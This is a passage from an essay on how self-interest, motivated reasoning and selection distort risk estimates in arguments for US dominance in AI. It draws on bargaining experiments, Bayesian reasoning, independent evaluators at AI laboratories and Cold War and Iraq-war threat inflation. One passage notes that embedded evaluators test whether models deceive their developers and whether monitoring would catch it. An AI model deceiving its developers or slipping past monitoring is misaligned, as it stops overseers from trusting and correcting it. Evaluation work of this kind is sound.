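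Hardly any of the evidence bears on the second number. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, but in those years it could not have overpowered the United States, and an attack on a neighbour risked a war it might lose. Its repression in Xinjiang shows how the party treats people it already controls. We can't tell from either whether the party would try to rule Brazil or France if it could do so safely, or whether it would be content to secure its own rule and take Taiwan. The AI+ Initiative doesn't help answer this question, because it is about factories, hospitals and an ageing workforce.

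Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the party's intentions. Perhaps nobody does, including its leaders. Sheehan told Liu that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Leaders who think this way may never have decided what they would do with the power to overrule every other government, and different people might be leading the party if it gained that power.

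## How interest distorts a risk estimate and how far to discount it

Outsiders can do little to check a claim about what China would do with a decisive advantage, so they have to decide how far to trust the person making it. Interest can distort that person's estimate in three ways. He may exaggerate on purpose. He may reach the convenient conclusion sincerely, through motivated reasoning. Or the distortion may come from selection, when a project attracts people who already believe in it and the most convinced become its leaders. Such leaders may have formed their views honestly, long before they could gain from them, as Tarun Chhabra apparently did before he joined Anthropic.

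How to correct an estimate depends on how interest distorted it. Someone who exaggerates on purpose privately believes a lower figure, which a leaked memo or questioning under oath might reveal. Neither would help if the person sincerely believes the inflated figure. If the distortion comes from selection, each person's reasoning may be sound, and the distortion shows only in a comparison of insiders with qualified people who stayed outside.

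### Experiments on convenient beliefs

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the belief if they fail, but their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. If Kunda is right that evidence limits the process, motivated reasoning should have the most effect where evidence is weakest. In the case for dominance, the evidence is weakest on what a rival would do with a decisive advantage.

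*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that measured such a bias in dollars. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, and earned a bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the real award, which was $30,560. The plaintiffs' average prediction was almost twice the defendants'.

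In one version, some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. When pairs learned their sides late, the plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions were closer together and more pairs settled. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the design relies on it being easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Almost nobody in the debate about AI gets to make an estimate before learning their side, since American and Chinese officials, for example, know which country they serve before they read their first report on the other.

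Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce self-serving bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining. Among the other students, the two sides' predictions differed by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Listing weaknesses cut the gap to $4,676, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

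Experience and knowledge don't seem to offer much protection either. Babcock and colleagues cite signs of the same bias among experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts. Thompson and Loewenstein found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) that more background information made self-serving readings stronger, presumably because it gave each side more to choose from. An executive or intelligence analyst who has read a thousand pages about China knows more than a critic who has read fifty, but he may also have had more chances to select facts that suit him.

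The participants were students playing for small sums or course grades, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In the debate over AI hegemony, much larger rewards, patriotism and like-minded colleagues could make the bias stronger, while public opponents could make it weaker.

A bias of the size seen in the laboratory could change the choice between dominance and parity. In the worked example, the benefits of dominance exceeded its harms by 0.040 to 0.022 once it also averted rival domination. If advocates had doubled the true benefits, those would be only 0.020, and parity would be better. Halving the benefits is probably too large a correction, because the factor of two separated two opposed sides and the truth may lie between them. Dividing by the square root of two, about 1.4, leaves benefits of 0.028, and dominance is still better. But if the advocates had also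 understated the harms by the same factor, those would rise to 0.031, and parity would be better. The factor of two comes from damages awards and is no guide to the error in a probability of war, but the example shows that a small bias can change the choice.

### Selection and the unilateralist's curse

Selection can produce a group with lopsided views even if nobody's reasoning is biased. Suppose that a quarter of 1,000 qualified engineers think an American lead in AI is vital, and that a company hires 40% of them but only 5% of the others. It ends up with 100 believers and about 38 doubters. A poll would find that 73% of its staff hold a view shared by 25% of the profession, but that result would mostly reflect whom the company hired.

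Amodei counts it as a strength that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came, by his account, because the company was known for some responsible practice. Such recruits probably worry more than most engineers about misalignment and have more faith that Anthropic should build the technology, so their agreement with him on either point is weak evidence that he is right.

Selection also affects who acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want the common good, but each has to estimate whether the step would serve it. The step happens if even one member thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

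Suppose that an attempt to gain a decisive advantage would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale, and that several countries could make the attempt. None of them is selfish or biased, but each estimates the value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of 1. A single country then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the attempt worthwhile. The chance that at least one of n countries goes ahead is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is about 50% with four countries and 58% with five.

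Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their data, defer to others, or correct their estimate on their own by assuming it is the most optimistic in the group and asking whether the step still looks good. In a version of the model where steps are as likely to be good as bad, someone should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if two people could act, and above 1 if four could. One of the paper's examples is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who set off Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German one, and later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

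Two assumptions limit how well the model fits AI. The first is that countries' errors are independent, but governments that rely on the same few commentators will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong attempt would be 16% regardless of the number of countries. The second is that the step has the same value whoever takes it, but advocates of American dominance think Chinese dominance would be far worse. The model is therefore relevant to whether anyone should seek a decisive advantage, but is little help in judging which country would use it better.

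The curse can also work against an agreement. When every member has to consent, the most pessimistic member determines the outcome, so one government with an exaggerated fear of cheating can block a treaty that would have been good for all. A state that rejects such a treaty and then races has twice acted on its own judgement against that of the others.

### Yudkowsky's reason to distrust oneself

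The agents Bostrom and colleagues describe make honest, random errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that human errors about power are not random. People may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are morally better than the current rulers, to take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. Ancestors who did this had more children, so the pattern could spread without anyone planning it.

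If that is right, people will feel that their own rule would benefit others whether or not it would, so the feeling is little evidence. Looking harder doesn't help, because a distorted judgement seems to them like a plain view of the facts. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He words it this way because, if the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really was.

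Yudkowsky still thinks that consequences decide what is right. He supports the rule because people with this flaw do better by following it than by judging each case. He would not apply it to an AI that lacked the flaw, and he thinks minds with the opposite bias, which overestimated how much their own gains hurt others, would need the opposite rule. He also considers it a dodge to say that the philosophers' dilemma, in which killing one person would certainly save five, never arises because no human can be certain enough of such facts. In his view, the world does force such choices on people.

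The moral case for dominance is the kind of argument he distrusts. Its advocates have concluded that humanity would be best off if their own country, and sometimes their own company, held the power. Aschenbrenner's trust in the American constitutional tradition may be justified, but an American advocate would probably feel that trust even if it were not.

Yudkowsky offers no data for his evolutionary story, although the bargaining experiments support a self-serving bias whatever its origin. His rule forbids cheating, but a country that gets ahead through research and export restrictions is not obviously cheating. Governments also have courts, legislatures and elections to restrain a leader who is wrong about himself, though a secret project would weaken all of them.

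The most serious reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that holding back may hand power to somebody else. A would-be ruler who distrusts himself can step aside and hope that nobody rules, but a country whose rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has to weigh its distrust of itself against its distrust of the rival. The argument is therefore strongest when parity is a real option, which advocates of dominance tend to deny. They may be right, but the denial also serves their interests, so it deserves the same suspicion. The argument also doesn't settle how far to discount a risk estimate, unless one adopts Yudkowsky's rule as a firm constraint and stops estimating altogether.

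### What an interested warning is worth

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a fallacy, since people with something to gain are often right. A company that sells flood defences may be right that a flood is coming, but its warning is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to sell. We can use probability theory to calculate the difference by comparing how much more likely each speaker is to raise the alarm when the threat is real than when it isn't.

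Suppose a listener initially thinks a threat has a 10% chance of being real. One speaker would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the threat were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The chance that the threat is real and he raises the alarm is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. The chance of a false alarm is 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54. After the alarm, the listener should put the probability that the threat is real at 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), which is about 14%. The table adds two other speakers and shows what the listener should believe if each speaker keeps quiet.

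| Alarm if the threat is real | Alarm if it is not | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A warning from someone who would raise the alarm whether or not the threat was real should leave a listener's 10% estimate unchanged. The estimate should fall below 10% only if the speaker is more likely to warn when a threat is false than when it is real. A listener who concludes that China must be harmless because defence contractors call it dangerous has therefore overcorrected. Silence can be more informative than a warning. If someone who usually gains by raising the alarm doesn't raise it, the estimate should fall from 10% to 3%.

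Warnings from several interested speakers can together be good evidence, but only if the speakers judge independently. Three independent warnings like the one in the second row would raise 10% to about 27%. If all three speakers are repeating one briefing, their warnings count as one, and the listener should stay at 14%. Much of the American discussion of China is probably nearer to the second case, because the same few people have often moved between government, companies and research institutes.

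The hard part is choosing the number in the second column, the chance of an alarm without a threat. Past false alarms are the best evidence for it, and they are easier to count for an industry or a ministry than for one person. Motivated reasoning and selection raise this chance, as lying does, so a listener doesn't need to know whether a speaker is sincere.

A speaker's interest is a reason to discount claims that rest on the speaker's word, and it bears only indirectly on evidence that others can check. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on DeepSeek, but a US government centre ran the tests that exposed DeepSeek's weak safeguards, and other laboratories could repeat them. Anthropic still chose which tests to cite, and its interest could have affected that choice. Lawfare sensibly advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views with healthy scepticism, because his financial stake might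 alter his analysis.

### Testimony against interest

A warning counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interests, because he would seldom give it if it were false. Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development looks like such a warning, since his company makes its money from better models. If an executive would make such a call 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it was not, hearing it should raise a listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 40%. But if the call would suit him anyway, and he would make it 40% rather than 10% of the time when the danger was not real, that belief should rise only to 14%.

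In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives reasons to think a coordinated slowdown would suit Amodei. Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown imposed on everyone hurts the leader least, since its competitors lose the chance to catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

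Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says. But he argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his concern, as he was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He concludes that Amodei should not set the pace and that governments should enforce the law against AI companies more aggressively. Someone who fully accepts Amodei's estimate of the danger can agree with that conclusion, because it is about who should have authority.

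Some parts of the plan are better evidence of sincerity than others. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic whatever other companies did, which is a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than delaying a model. Limits on the whole industry would burden Anthropic less, and might even protect its position. Export controls on chips would hurt its Chinese competitors. So the essay is moderately good evidence that Amodei fears misalignment, and much weaker evidence that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Their companies would have had reason to object if the plan merely froze Anthropic's lead, but responding favourably committed them to very little.

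Other critics regard the warnings of doom themselves as a sales technique. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* alleges regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit established firms. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generics never reach the market. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, and such tests could be hardest on open models, which anyone can download. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* reports that analysts call his warnings "doom trolling" and links them to a planned share offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. The New Republic mocked the idea that Amodei, who is growing rich from his products, should also supply the plan for stopping them from killing everybody.

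The charge is a good reason to raise the number in the second column, but it does not show that the number is near 90%. Amodei worked on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so the company's valuation can't have caused his original belief, though selection may explain why someone with that belief runs the company. Telling customers and voters that a product might kill them also has commercial drawbacks. And the second Washington Examiner article defends open models as a key to winning the technology race, so it appeals to the fear of losing to a rival, which has served companies' interests just as well as the fear of AI.

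Fear of China is a reason to seek dominance, while fear of misalignment is a reason to seek parity, unless AI can be made safe only with a long lead. A leading American laboratory gains most if the public believes that AI is extremely dangerous, that China must not get it first, and that a careful American company should therefore build it. Anthropic holds roughly this view, which may be true. But people at Anthropic would find it easy to believe even if it were false, so an outsider should discount each of the three claims separately.

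### Reducing reliance on interested parties

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. If speakers state their investments, employers and funders, listeners can choose a better number for the second column. Disclosure probably helps the speakers less, because people in the bargaining experiments stayed biased after learning about the bias. Writing down the weaknesses of their own case did help them, and a government could require the same of anyone who submits an estimate of the Chinese threat. Under that rule, OpenAI's submission to the White House would have had to include the best reasons for doubting that looser copyright rules would keep America ahead. A company could list only weak objections, so the requirement would work better if an opponent judged the list.

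Forecasters from countries that would be neither the hegemon nor its main rival could help with the estimates that national loyalty affects most. A panel from Brazil, India, Kenya and Switzerland could estimate the chances that the United States and China would each abuse a decisive advantage. These forecasters would lack secret intelligence, and they might have biases of their own, since their governments get chips, weapons and loans from one side or the other. But their biases would differ from those of Americans and from one another's, so an average over many countries should cancel some of them. An organiser could also describe two unnamed states and ask for estimates before revealing which is which, though most forecasters would probably guess.

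In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree in advance what would count against each of them. The eight-week exercise between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI worked much like this, and it hardly changed their estimates. An exercise on dominance might pair Anthropic's policy staff with Jeffrey Ding and ask them to name outcomes over the next two years that they predict differently, such as how long a new AI capability takes to reach ordinary military units.

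The most ambitious check began in late 2026, when AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It says it therefore shows the information to evaluators, who can publish reasoned conclusions and should hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

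The first results show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same document. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement, though not false, conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had about a question that directly affects how much time is left for safety work.

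METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could have suspected this but could not have given grounds for it.

Readers still cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions and have to take it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk and to reveal the cuts. Trusting METR is still an improvement on trusting Anthropic, because METR has less to gain.

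OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. The table gives the terms for METR at Anthropic and for three of the four evaluators at OpenAI. The fourth, also METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.

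| Evaluator | Arrangement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks, without payment | OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
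| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds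 Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that evaluators who work alongside its staff for far less will eventually apply for one. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest, which addresses part of the concern, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. METR has also admitted, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that its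 need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed that assessment, including an option for them to withdraw silently. A law that required access and let a regulator choose the evaluators would remove much of this pressure.

Even with better terms, embedded evaluators could improve only some of the estimates. They can find out whether models deceive their developers, whether monitoring would catch the deception, and how fast AI is speeding up its own development. These findings bear on the total risk of misalignment. If evaluators return often enough, they may also see whether safety work suffers when competition intensifies, which would be direct evidence about Δm. But they work only at American companies, so they cannot compare the risk there with the risk at a Chinese laboratory. They also learn nothing about whether Beijing would attack a data centre to prevent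 an American breakthrough, or whether Washington would attack one to prevent a Chinese breakthrough. The people who know most about that work for the two governments, where no outside evaluators are embedded.

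## Earlier arguments for dominance and how their estimates turned out

The United States has held a large lead over a rival before, and some people urged it to use or extend that lead because they thought certain dangers were likely. Historians can now check some of the estimates behind that advice.

### Russell and the atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, began to write about using this monopoly. *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945) observed that Americans could use their "temporary superiority" to impose disarmament on every country that was not a close military ally. Russell thought this might require one or two wars, but that they would be short. He feared that the American government was too scrupulous to do this,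 and hoped instead that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony" over everyone else.

In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused it. Russell soon proposed more specifically that the West threaten war unless Moscow accepted such controls. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) traces how his estimate of whether the threat would work changed. In 1947 he thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. In March 1948, after Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, he offered no opinion. That May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he still recommended the threat.

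Russell could keep supporting the policy while losing confidence in it because he thought war was coming anyway. In an Amsterdam lecture that a newspaper reported in October 1947 as *Europe's Fate in New War*, he predicted that once Russia had a store of atomic bombs, it would make demands in China, Persia and Greece that America would resent. Blitz reports in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wrote in 1948 that he expected a war, and that he later put the chances at six to four.

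Suppose that a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would do 1 unit of harm, a war afterwards would do 10, and a successful threat would end the danger for good. If a later war is 60% likely, doing nothing has an expected harm of 6, while making the threat has an expected harm of at most 1. But if a later war is only 5% likely, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.5, and the threat is better only if Moscow is more likely than not to give in. In the 5% case, the advice in the letter to Marseille would have raised the expected harm.

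The war did not come. Russell had listed six possible futures in the same 1948 article. His first choice was an agreement to divide the world into two blocs, which he thought unlikely, and his second was an early war that America won. He considered it highly improbable that Russia would return to capitalism. As Blitz points out, the world did divide into two blocs, and Soviet communism later collapsed.

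Russell had little to gain from his estimate. He held no government office, and the controversy led him to resign the honorary presidency of the Cambridge Labour Club. His mistake seems to have come from expecting Stalin to behave as Hitler had. He had supported the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s and afterwards decided that he had been wrong. The American diplomat George Kennan, who studied the same Soviet government, argued that its leaders were in no hurry because they thought their victory inevitable, and that open threats would make it harder for them to back down. Kennan's forecast was better and was available at the time, and Blitz criticises Russell for never responding to it.

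Scholars still argue over whether Russell advocated preventive war, meaning a war that a state starts because it expects to fight later on worse terms. Perkins says he did, conditionally. Blitz says he only proposed a threat meant to avoid war, and contrasts him with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the American military on nuclear weapons. A magazine article quotes von Neumann second-hand as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" His work gave him a professional stake in nuclear weapons, but his hostility to communism went back to his youth in Hungary.

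The Pentagon drew up secret plans for a surprise nuclear attack between 1946 and 1950, Perkins reports, though armed forces plan for many wars they don't want. In 1950 the policy paper NSC-68 advised against preventive war. It predicted that most Americans would find a surprise attack unacceptable and that a satisfactory international order would be difficult to create afterwards, whereas Russell had counted on victory to produce a world government. In the calculation for AI, this amounts to a higher value than Russell's for d, the harm done by dominance itself.

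### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous lead in missiles. The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs American intelligence expected to be ready around mid-1961. The figures come from two CIA documents, the internal review *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

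| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | As many as 500 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| May 1961 | CIA | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 |

The real number was four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The United States had its first ICBM ready in September 1959 and was never behind. Greg Thielmann explains part of the confusion in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Until January 1960, the Defense Department's figures showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people compared them with the number the United States planned to build.

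The Air Force gave the highest estimate and had the most to gain, since a large Soviet force would justify a large American one under its command. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes how the alarm spread. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that there had been many more. Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, took Lanphier to see the director of the CIA. An investigation found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier argued that six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles. He was right, but he concluded that the CIA had missed tests, when in fact the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong.

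John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the missile gap in his successful 1960 run for president. Day rejects the common story that officials kept the truth from him until he took office. Thielmann cites a historian's judgement that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him. Once Kennedy was president, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the gap a myth that "did great harm" in a conversation Kennedy secretly recorded. The conversation features in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

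Self-interest does not explain most of the error. The Air Force's estimate of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 was 50 times too high, but the CIA had no missiles to buy and its estimate was nearly 40 times too high. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they stood to gain from a low estimate, yet theirs was still 12 times too high. A reader who rejected the Air Force's estimate as self-serving would still have greatly overestimated the Soviet force.

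The agencies shared an assumption about what Moscow wanted. Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of targets in the United States, and had calculated that it would need about 500 bombers to do so. Air Force analysts then interpreted the evidence to fit that number. They supposed that a Moscow factory made its planes in batches of ten, until CIA economists noticed that the serial numbers on the tails always ran in fives. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force Intelligence kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The estimate of Soviet strength was therefore largely a guess about Soviet intentions. Estimates of Chinese AI can go wrong in the same way if analysts start by assuming that Beijing wants superintelligence and then work out what it must be building.

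The agencies also felt unable to admit ignorance. Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible for the joint estimates, dictated a note in February 1961 that survives with the CIA review. He said the evidence on how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed was so fragmentary that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It would have given none for a less important weapon, he wrote, but the ICBM was too dangerous for that. Policymakers thus received precise figures because the stakes were high, even though the evidence was poor. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and estimated the ICBM force more accurately, though they did poorly on medium-range missiles.

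The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Thielmann quotes him telling his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Weaker states often have this motive to exaggerate, so their boasts do not independently confirm the claims of people on the other side with a stake in the matter.

Better intelligence settled the question. From August 1960 American satellites photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. The US State Department's 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* records that by that summer analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had identified only five confirmed or possible sites. AI may not allow such a clear answer. Satellites cannot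 show whether a country plans to rule others, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate.

### Snyder on who sells expansion

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand until they harm themselves. He argued that the benefits of a conquest or an arms programme go mainly to a few groups, such as an armed service, an industry or a colonial administration, while the burden is spread over everyone else. These groups have more reason to organise, and they tend to know more about the foreign danger than anyone who might contradict them, so they can present their own project as necessary for the whole nation.

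Snyder calls the beliefs they spread myths of empire. One is that a single loss will cause other countries to fall in turn. Another is that the enemy is very dangerous but will back down if confronted. Groups with different aims often support one another's projects, so a state can end up with more commitments than any one of them wanted. Leaders may also come to believe what they first said to win support.

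This fits the missile gap fairly well. The Air Force produced most of the early intelligence on Soviet bombers and missiles and would have operated the American weapons built in response, while Convair and the Democrats each stood to benefit from the alarm in their own way. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying about China to the cases Snyder describes. But British aircraft makers also profited from rearmament in the 1930s, when the German threat was real.

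Snyder expected democracies to correct such myths better than other states, because the people who pay for expansion can vote and because open debate exposes weak claims.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

By 2002 the United States had no military equal, and its National Security Strategy of that September promised forces strong enough to dissuade any rival from trying to match them. The strategy also argued for striking first, even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. The reason it gave, in a sentence that Blitz quotes, was that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction".

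The journalist Ron Suskind described a more extreme version in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda leaders. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by 100. Suskind argues that this thinking then spread through the administration's policy, including on Iraq.

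In public, however, officials said they were sure of the threat from Iraq, rather than arguing that a 1% chance justified an invasion. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume work on weapons once sanctions ended. Like Khrushchev, he had a reason to look stronger than he was, and he let others wonder what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran. The war and the violence that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

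The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why public debate had not corrected the claims. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), he argued that much of the evidence against them was available before the war. UN inspectors, for example, had reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He also argued that senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001, so they had a political goal that the threat served. Kaufmann gave five reasons for the failure:

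- Officials could frame the issue to suit their case, for example by treating Saddam and al-Qaeda as parts of one danger.
- They controlled the intelligence, and could publish what helped them and keep the doubts secret.
- The public gives a president more authority on foreign policy than it gives his critics.
- Journalists, independent experts and the opposition party did not challenge the claims effectively.
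- The attacks of September 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis, in which people were less sceptical.

In 2002, US officials said that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although experts at the Energy Department thought they were for rockets. The *New York Times* reported the officials' view on 8 September, and Vice President Cheney cited the newspaper on television the same morning. Viewers could easily have mistaken the report for independent confirmation of the officials' claim.

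Kaufmann's argument is weaker for the general claim that Iraq had forbidden weapons, because governments that opposed the war, including those of France and Germany, also suspected that it had some. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that political pressure explains little of the agencies' error. He thought better analysis would have made them less confident but would not have reversed their judgement. If he is right, Iraq resembles the missile gap, in which most analysts made the same mistake and political leaders used the most frightening version of it. But lower confidence might have mattered a great deal, because a government that admitted it was unsure would have found it harder to refuse the inspectors a few more months.

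### What these failures can establish

A forecast of war can be reasonable even if peace follows. Suppose someone in 1948 thought Russell's 60% estimate of the chance of a great war and a more hopeful 10% estimate were equally likely to be right. Peace had a 40% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second. Once peace had lasted, that person should have lowered the probability they gave Russell's view from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, a drop that falls far short of refuting it.

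Peace also came close to failing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Rendall and colleagues warn that the absence of nuclear war so far has made states behave as if deterrence will work for ever. These near misses make Russell's fear look more reasonable, but they don't show that his remedy would have been safer, since an ultimatum in 1948 would have created its own crisis.

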